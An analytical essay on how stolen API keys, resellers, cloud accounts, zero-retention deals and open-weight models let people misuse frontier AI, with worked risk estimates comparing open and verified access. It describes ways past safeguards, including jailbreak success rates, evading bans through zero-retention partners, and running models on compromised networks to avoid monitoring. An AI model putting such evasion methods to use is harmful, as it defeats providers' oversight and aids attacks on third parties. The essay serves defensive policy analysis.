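Some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a reseller called Jet Night that charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

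If the whole bill came from those calls, each one cost up to $2. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly plans to pay such a bill itself. Google believes the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

Jet Night's customers don't need to know how to steal a key or whose key they are using. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the thefts and cancelled their keys. Cancelling a key interrupts misuse, but the reseller has to find the replacement, so the customer's cost (c in the earlier formula) stays at $60 a month however many keys the victims cancel.

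### The supply of stolen access

Criminals can collect keys and logins in bulk with malware that copies them from infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Criminals gave the data away on 2 August 2026 to advertise their paid service. Okta looked for API keys and session tokens. A session token keeps a person logged in, so a thief with a working one may be able to use the account without a password.

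| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired | Computers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |

The Google and Microsoft tokens cover all of each company's services, including email, so they don't show how many people used the companies' AI models. Anthropic's figures are more informative. About 7% of the computers held a Claude login, and 29% of those logins hadn't expired. OpenAI uses a different kind of token, which Okta counted separately. Okta also found 24 working API keys, about one for every 245 computers, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two services that offer other companies' models.

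An unexpired token may still fail if, for example, the owner's employer has ended the session. The data also mixes business and private accounts. At least one computer belonged to someone who had downloaded a video game containing hidden malware, so the sample may reflect home computers more than office ones. Even so, this was a fairly small batch of data that criminals chose to give away.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that sellers offer AI access at discounts of 70% to 90%, through stolen accounts and fraudulent new ones. Okta, Kirk's employer, sells software that detects stolen logins, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

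People who buy cheap access to a model can become victims themselves. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly connected its customers to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' real Claude logins, which it sold to other resellers. An employee who tried the service to save money could have given criminals a way into the employer's account.

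### Expensive thefts and dangerous ones

The thefts that cost the most are probably the easiest to notice. Suppose a company normally sends 100,000 requests a day at 10 cents each, for a daily bill of $10,000. A reseller who adds 500,000 requests raises that day's bill to $60,000, while a hacker who adds 200 raises it to only $10,020, which nobody is likely to question.

According to Anthropic, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company's identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. An activist ran an entire month-long campaign against European political parties and media on stolen keys, and the activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. In both cases, the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

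Stolen API keys also mislead investigators, because the activity appears under the owner's name. The police may first contact a company that knows nothing about the attack. Thieves also get computing power at the owner's expense, and they can sell the keys.

Some criminals now build products that rely on stolen API keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool whose buyers supply stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The seller claimed that the tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the advertisement, couldn't verify this.

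One theft can expose several providers. The criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model obtained keys for more than one provider from a single AI company, then used them for further attacks. Companies that connect customers to many models are therefore valuable targets.

A spending cap would have limited the damage from Jet Night but would hardly have affected the hackers. Restricting a key to a list of the company's own network addresses works against both, unless the thief is already inside that network. OpenAI tells customers to set up such a list before they use GPT-6 Cyber.

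### Employees

Protecting a company's keys doesn't stop an employee from misusing its access, because the employee is already allowed to log in. None of the hacking operations that Anthropic describes in its September report depended on an employee abusing a business customer's account. That is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare, because an employer may dismiss the person without telling anyone, and the provider may not know that a chemist's or security tester's request was unrelated to their job.

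Employees have more reason than anonymous users to fear discovery. If losing the job would cost someone $50,000 and the employer has a 10% chance of noticing the misuse, the expected penalty is $5,000, compared with $22 for the anonymous user in the earlier example. But as with verified users, the risk of losing a job deters few people if nobody looks at how they use the model.

Employers are getting better tools for monitoring their AI accounts. Okta has connected one of its products to Anthropic's Claude Compliance API so that a company's security staff can see who uses Claude and who has administrator rights. This should help them find a former employee's account that is still active. To catch a current employee misusing Claude, they would also have to look at that person's requests. If fifty people share one API key, even the employer may not be able to tell who sent a request.

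Sometimes the business customer itself is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of creating a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that MiniMax can collect customers' conversations and train its own models on them. The shell company has no obvious link to MiniMax.

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime could train a model on Claude's answers without requesting them itself. Checking SenseTime's identity would not have prevented this, because the people who had the conversations were customers of other companies.

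### The customer's own users

Many businesses pay for a model to offer it to the public, for example in a tutoring app or an airline's help service. Suppose one has 5 million users and asks them only for an email address. If 1 in 10,000 is a misuser, 500 misusers are using the model through one verified account. Since this is open consumer deployment through another company, an estimate of misuse has to include all 5 million people in N instead of counting the business as one user.

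A product with a narrow purpose is less useful to people who want to misuse it, because the business can instruct the model to discuss only one topic, such as flights. But these limits don't always hold. Markovic reports that Google has seen people manipulate customer-service chatbots into writing code.

In its instructions to developers, OpenAI divides the job of monitoring these users between itself and its customer. *Safety best practices* recommends that the customer attach a "safety identifier" to each request, though OpenAI doesn't require it. The customer makes the identifier by hashing the user's name or email address, or converting it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. The same person gets the same string each time, so OpenAI can link their requests without learning who they are.

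According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks a user's identifier if it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules. The business customer is then responsible for preventing that person from opening another account. If a customer's users keep breaking the rules, the customer's whole company can lose access.

If a business customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity activity by temporarily cutting off a single user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the entire organisation. A company with millions of honest users therefore has a strong reason to supply identifiers.

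OpenAI looks for misuse but depends on the customer to make a ban last. If the customer's sign-up page asks only for an email address, a blocked user can easily get a new identifier by signing up with another address. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session identifier, which may last only one visit.

Mistaken blocks are also hard to fix, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier. The customer would have to give the honest user a new identifier while making sure that misusers can't get one the same way.

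More than one company may stand between the user and the provider. Vercel gives software developers access to models from many companies, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how it can pass user identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the developer doesn't supply them, the requests of all the app's users may look like one customer's history.

Some users don't know whose model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of fraudulent accounts. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. One of them, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing video surveillance of a particular person. No identity check at Anthropic could have deterred this user, because they did not know they were using Anthropic's model.

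### Zero data retention

A provider may have fewer records of a verified business than of an ordinary consumer. Under a *zero-data-retention* agreement, the provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Businesses have good reasons to want this. A law firm has to protect its clients' secrets, and a hospital has to protect its patients' records. A hacker could steal any extra copy, or a court could demand it. Some businesses must also follow rules about where they store their data.

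The provider can still run a filter on each request as it arrives, but it may lose the user's history. Many slightly suspicious requests can together be strong evidence of misuse, but a provider that deletes each one can't combine them unless it keeps at least a running score for each user. Its staff also can't read a newly discovered misuser's past requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to prevent this problem by requiring customers of its most capable models, including Fable 5, to let it keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule applied even to customers who used the models through another company's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that it overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated. The rule did not affect people with consumer subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time.

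Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the planned replacement, customers with zero-retention policies will keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies. OpenAI had meanwhile announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts or answers.

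Records on a customer's own servers could help catch a thief or a dishonest employee if the customer cooperates and the thief can't delete them. They are much less useful if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's approach doesn't depend on the customer's honesty in the same way, but it leaves human investigators with less to examine if the automated system misses something.

### A platform for virologists

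One of Anthropic's biology cases involved both hidden users and missing records. In May 2026, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. A military research institute would have done the work.

Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform normally sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content from Anthropic. Its developers had also used Claude through resellers and fake accounts that lacked that protection, which seems to be how Anthropic learned so much about them.

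Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the platform's operator regained access within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's filters worked without any retained data and still restricted what the scientists could get, and the platform's developers arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

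Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that providers can offer advanced biological abilities safely only if they verify users and retain some data. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with dropping the 30-day rule, unless customers keep adequate records and hand them over when Anthropic asks.

### Buying through a cloud company

Businesses can also buy access to a model from a cloud company such as Amazon instead of from the model's developer. The cloud company then handles the account and billing, so the developer may know little about the customer.

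*Data retention*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a special requirement for certain models, apparently including Claude Fable 5. To use them, customers must choose a setting that lets Amazon keep their data and share it with the model's maker. This isn't the default setting, which suggests that the maker normally receives less data.

This arrangement protects confidentiality, since a bank that already trusts Amazon with its data may not want to send it to another company. But it also makes the maker depend on the cloud company's sign-up checks. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller called Poison Claude, with 872 active users, that said its low prices came from Amazon accounts with promotional credits. Anthropic could require a passport from every new direct customer and still not identify any of these users.

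### Which risks move to the customer

Requiring customers to be verified businesses has very different effects on the different sources of misuse.

| Who misuses the model | Risk compared with open consumer access | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A business customer's management | Much lower, except at companies created for misuse | The provider |
| An employee acting alone | Probably lower per person, but there is little evidence | Mainly the employer |
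| A thief with the customer's key | Possibly higher, because the thief inherits the customer's reputation and spending limits | The customer can cancel the key, and either may notice the theft |
| A member of the public using the customer's product | Similar, unless the product is narrow or the customer checks identities | The provider can detect misuse, but the customer has to keep the person out |

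The customer also takes on much of the burden. It has to protect its keys, supervise its employees and keep banned users from returning, and it may have to pay for whatever a thief does with a stolen key.

But the customer pays only for the stolen computing, not for the harm to other people. With a million dollars at stake, Jet Night's victim had good reason to improve its security. A company whose stolen key helps a hacker break into a shop might lose a few hundred dollars, while the shop loses far more. Left to themselves, businesses will probably put more effort into preventing thefts that cost them a lot of money than thefts that endanger others.

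Providers can partly correct this by making a customer's access depend on its security. Anthropic does this with its seven-day limit on keys for security professionals, and OpenAI does it by warning that a whole organisation can lose access if its users repeatedly break the rules. That warning will be less convincing to a customer that pays so much that OpenAI would be reluctant to cut it off.

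## A worked estimate for open and verified access

Suppose a provider can offer the same model, with the same safeguards, either to anyone with an email address or only to organisations whose identity it has checked. The formula N × m × a × s gives a rough estimate of how many prohibited requests for help with hacking would succeed in a year under each arrangement.

The estimate treats unskilled and capable misusers separately because an unskilled misuser's attempt is a short conversation, often with a prompt copied from someone else, while a capable misuser's attempt takes about 30 hours of work.

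### The inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, open | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | Assumed |
| Users, verified | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | Assumed |
| Unskilled misusers, open | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | High borrowed from a social platform, others assumed |
| Unskilled misusers, verified | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
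| Capable misusers, open | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |
| Capable misusers, verified | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Assumed |
| Attempts per unskilled misuser, open | 2 | 20 | 100 | Low measured on an AI service, others assumed |
| Attempts per unskilled misuser, verified | 2 | 5 | 20 | Low measured on an AI service, others assumed |
| Attempts per capable misuser, open | 1 | 10 | 50 | Low measured on an AI service, others assumed |
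| Attempts per capable misuser, verified | 1 | 5 | 10 | Low measured on an AI service, others assumed |
| Success rate, unskilled, both services | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% | Low and high measured on AI services, middle assumed |
| Success rate, capable, both services | 0.2% | 2% | 50% | Middle measured on an AI service, others assumed |

Even the measured numbers fit the question poorly. The 3 in 1,000 is the share of registered voters who spread most of the fake news on Twitter in 2020, and sharing a story is much easier than planning a cyberattack. The low figure of two attempts comes from a Grok sample in which misusers obtained an average of 1.8 intimate images each. That sample missed most conversations and all failed requests, so the real number of attempts was higher.

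The other measurements come from Anthropic's tests of its filters against requests about weapons. Invited testers spent an average of 26 hours each, about one long attempt. The success rate was about 1 in 100,000 per human query, 4.4% per computer-written jailbreak prompt and 2% per 30 hours of skilled work. The high figure of 50% is a guess based on the UK AI Security Institute's record of getting past safeguards.

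The most debatable assumption is that capable misusers are ten times as common among verified users as among open users, because some people will pursue a useful model wherever it is. In the middle case, one of the open service's 100 capable misusers gets into the verified service, and in the high case five do.

### The result

| Group | Misusers (N × m) | Attempts each (a) | Success rate (s) | Expected successes |
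|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, unskilled | 100 million × 1/10,000 = 10,000 | 20 | 1/1,000 | 200 |
| Open, capable | 100 million × 1/1 million = 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Verified, unskilled | 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 | 5 | 1/1,000 | 0.005 |
| Verified, capable | 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |

The open service has 220 expected successes a year. The verified service has 0.105, or about one every ten years, which is roughly 2,100 times fewer.

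Most of that difference arises because the verified service has 1,000 times fewer users, which would greatly reduce misuse even without identity checks. Per million users, the open service has 2.2 successes and the verified service has 1.05, so verification only halves the rate. If capable misusers were as rare on the verified service as on the open one, its rate would be 0.15 per million, about 15 times lower than the open service's.

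Unskilled people account for 91% of successful misuse on the open service, while capable people account for 95% on the verified one.

### Which inputs decide the result

The estimate for the open service ranges from 0.004 successes a year, with every input at its low value, to more than 13 million, with every input at its high value. This range makes the estimate useless as a prediction, but changing one input at a time shows which unknowns matter most.

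| Input changed from low to high | Successes, open | Successes, verified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 22 to 2,200 | 0.005 to 1.05 |
| Share of unskilled misusers | 40 to 6,020 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Share of capable misusers | 202 to 400 | 0.015 to 0.51 |
| Attempts per unskilled misuser | 40 to 1,020 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Attempts per capable misuser | 202 to 300 | 0.025 to 0.21 |
| Success rate, unskilled | 22 to 8,820 | 0.10 to 0.32 |
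| Success rate, capable | 202 to 700 | 0.015 to 2.5 |

The open service's total depends mostly on the number of unskilled misusers and their success rate. A filter that halved that rate would reduce the total from 220 to 120. The same filter would reduce the verified service's total only from 0.105 to 0.1025, because nearly all of that total depends on how many capable people get in and how often they succeed.

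The number of users seems to matter a great deal on the verified service only because the calculation assumes that the number of capable misusers grows with the user base. If exactly one capable misuser got in regardless of the service's size, growth from 5,000 to 1 million users would raise the total only from 0.10 to 0.15.

Changing any single input leaves the open service with at least 200 times as many successes as the verified one. The comparison per user is much more sensitive to the inputs. If five capable people got into the verified service instead of one, it would have about 5 successes per million users, more than twice the open service's rate.

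### Adding stolen and resold access

So far the verified service has only its own customers, but outsiders can also reach it through stolen keys and resellers. If K outsiders do so, the formula becomes:

**successes on the verified service = N × m × a × s + K × a × s**

The added term uses the outsiders' own values of a and s. If outsiders behave like misusers on the open service, an unskilled outsider makes 20 attempts and adds 0.02 successes a year, while a capable one makes 10 attempts and adds 0.2.

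About 11,000 unskilled outsiders, or 1,100 capable ones, would have to get into the verified service to close the gap of 219.9 successes between the two services. If the outsiders had the same mix of skill as the open service's 10,100 misusers, nearly that many would have to get in.

It takes far fewer outsiders to cancel the benefit of checking identities than to cancel the benefit of having fewer users. An open service with 100,000 users would have 0.22 successes a year, only 0.115 more than the verified service. Six unskilled outsiders or one capable outsider would make up that difference.

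Poison Claude, the reseller that relied on Amazon promotional credits, had 872 active users. If a reseller of that size resold access to the verified service and a tenth of its users were unskilled misusers, those misusers would add about 1.7 successes, which is 17 times as many as the service's own customers produce but less than 1% of the gap.

Nobody has published an estimate of K. Techzine reports that decoy AI systems set up by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. This is evidence of strong demand for other people's AI access, but one automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, so we can't tell from the total how many people were involved. Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour stealing AI access over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. That would increase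 K.

The calculation also assumes equal safeguards, although Anthropic and OpenAI relax theirs for vetted security professionals. If capable outsiders gained access to a relaxed version and their success rate rose from 2% to 50%, each would have five successes a year, and 44 of them would be enough to close the whole gap.

### Weighting successes by severity

A capable misuser may do much more damage per success than an unskilled one. Suppose each success causes 1 point of harm if the misuser is unskilled and 100 if the misuser is capable. Misuse of the open service then causes 200 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,200 points of harm a year, and misuse of the verified service causes about 10.

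Suppose five capable outsiders use stolen keys to access a relaxed version of the model. They add 25 successes and 2,500 points of harm. The verified service then has 25.1 successes, 89% fewer than the open service, but 2,510 points of harm, 14% more.

This reversal depends on the harm weights, because the open service still causes more harm if a capable user's success is less than about 39 times as harmful as an unskilled user's.

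Harm may also not follow skill so closely. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, skill explained only about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the risk score. If 4 of the 200 unskilled successes were as harmful as one by a capable user, the open service's total would rise to 2,596 points and the verified service would again cause less harm. So a provider would need to know how often beginners cause serious damage, as well as how many beginners it has.

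### The uplift model

A count of successes doesn't measure how much the AI helped, since some attackers would have succeeded without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "uplift model" that estimates the extra harm per year from making an AI assistant available.

The model covers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" here is a much larger project than in the estimate above, because a novice must spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The model needs these inputs:

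- the number of attempts per year, A
- the average damage from a successful attempt, D
- how long novices are willing to keep trying, described by a probability distribution f(t)
- the chance p(t) of succeeding after time t, both with no AI assistant and with one that has no safeguards
- the number of prohibited requests a novice would make per day, Q
- the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests, E(r)

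Experts on the threat estimate most of these, using tests of what the model can do. The last one comes from paid testers who try to get answers to a set of prohibited requests while the developer records how long they take. The risk in each situation is:

**risk = A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The integral is the average chance of success, given how long different novices are willing to spend. Safeguards enter through a second equation:

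**p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)**

In other words, after r answered requests a novice has the same chance of success with either version of the model, but has spent E(r) longer on the guarded one. Some people give up before then. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which seems to be a misprint.)

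Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each success causes $10 million in damage. A novice needs 50 days of work with an unguarded model, or 200 days without AI, to have a 10% chance of success. Anyone who stops sooner has no chance. Half of novices would spend at least 50 days, 30% at least 110, 20% at least 150 and 10% at least 200.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who last that long | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
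|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 200 | 10% | $10 million | – |
| No safeguards | 50 | 50% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Safeguards, accounts easy to replace | 110 | 30% | $30 million | $20 million |
| Safeguards, accounts hard to replace | 150 | 20% | $20 million | $10 million |

In both versions with safeguards, the novice spends 60 days looking for ways past the safeguards. When accounts are hard to replace, the novice also loses two days to each of 20 bans, or 40 days in total. In this example, making bans hard to evade halves the uplift without improving the filters.

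Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban testers but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as using stolen identities. These include some of the most important methods, so the estimate of how hard it is to evade a ban still depends heavily on expert judgement.

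The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time and independent of one another. It doesn't include the number of users, so a developer would have to supply a different value of A to compare open and verified access. If only 5 of the 100 novices could get into the verified service, and they were typical of the rest, the uplift would fall from $10 million to $500,000. The other 95 would still make their attempts without the service.

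Shared jailbreaks violate the assumption of independence, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool of users may find and spread them. They propose testing the safeguards continuously and correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly became available, so a month was fast enough. But the simulation did not include new attackers drawn by the jailbreak. The surge in requests to Grok after Musk's post suggests that publicity can attract them within days.

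Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, because the developer may not have a month to react. It also leaves out capable attackers, who in the estimate above produce most of the successes on the verified service.

### Displacement to open-weight models

The uplift model compares an AI assistant with no assistant, but attackers can now use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose an open-weight model in the example gave novices a 10% chance of success after 110 days. The damage would be $30 million a year even without the guarded model. A guarded model that took 150 days would add no damage, because attackers would use the faster open-weight model.

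How much verification achieves therefore depends on how good open-weight models are. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

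The gap is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at four months in May 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a gap of 93 days in December.

The UK institute's own tests gave a similar estimate for cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

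Individual tests can give a different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on a test of exploiting them. Finding a known flaw is only one part of an attack, so Epoch's index is probably a better guide to the overall gap.

Someone who switches to an open-weight model loses some capability but avoids most of the safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused the UK institute's tasks, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals.

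These models are already useful to capable attackers. Software makers sometimes publish a fix in their source code before users receive the update, which can reveal the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that UNC6508, a spy group allegedly linked to China, ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The group targets academic, medical and military research. Running the models there would have kept its prompts away from AI providers' monitoring.

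*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the group also used the victims' computing power. Detection therefore depended more on the victims' own security. Research institutions already use a lot of computing power, which makes extra use easier to miss. A passport check at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected this activity.

But not everyone switches. In February 2026, Google described an underground service called Xanthorox that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The market for stolen keys is further evidence that some criminals still prefer commercial models. Convenience may be part of the reason, since the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Renting that hardware requires an account with the company that owns it, which brings back some of the risk of discovery.

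### Subtracting displacement

If no access leaks, the verified service causes about 10 points of harm a year and the open service causes 2,200, so restricting access reduces the service's harm by about 2,190 points. Some of that harm will still happen through open-weight models.

Suppose that 1% of the open service's unskilled misusers and 20% of its capable ones switch when they lose access, or 100 and 20 people. They make as many attempts as before, 2,000 and 200 in total, but now the model never refuses. If each answer does a tenth as much harm as a successful evasion on the stronger model would have, the displaced harm is:

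**2,000 × 0.1 × 1 + 200 × 0.1 × 100 = 2,200 points**

This cancels the entire benefit, even though only about 1% of the misusers switched, because safeguards had been stopping 99.9% of unskilled attempts and 98% of capable ones. If each answer does only a hundredth as much harm, the displaced harm is 220 points, a tenth of the benefit.

The calculation may overstate the displaced harm, because someone who gets an answer the first time has less reason to keep asking. If each person who switches makes only one attempt, the displaced harm falls from 2,200 points to 210. The estimate includes only people who switch because they lost access, since anyone who would have used an open-weight model anyway causes the same harm under both arrangements.

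The result depends on how much worse the open-weight model is at the task. For a phishing email, it may be almost as good, so restricting access to a commercial model would achieve very little. For an ability that only the newest closed models have, a misuser who is denied access gets almost no help from open-weight models until they catch up.

### Whether a few months matter

The gap may mean that verification delays misuse only briefly. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' cybersecurity newsletter, takes this view. It says the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand believe it is no longer possible to keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious people, so organisations have to prepare for attacks. If attackers will have the same ability by next summer, a large system of identity checks may not justify the burden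 on honest users.

The UK institute's analysis supports the other reading, that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equivalent model after six and a half months, 350 flaws remain unrepaired. If the gap shrinks to four months, 600 remain. If attackers get access on the first day, they can exploit all 1,000.

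This argument works only if defenders use the delay to repair flaws. If nobody repairs anything, attackers still find 1,000 flaws and the harm starts later. A published repair can also help attackers until the update reaches users, as the Firefox result suggests. Defenders need access to the restricted model too, so a slow or overly strict verification process would waste part of the delay.

The two readings conflict less if the gap persists, because each new closed model would give defenders another head start, even though every ability would eventually become available to everyone. Whether the gap will persist is uncertain. The UK institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable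 at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A provider could take advantage of this by requiring verification for a new ability when it first appears and reconsidering the requirement once open-weight models match it. After that, the check would still inconvenience security professionals, but capable attackers could avoid it by using an open-weight model.
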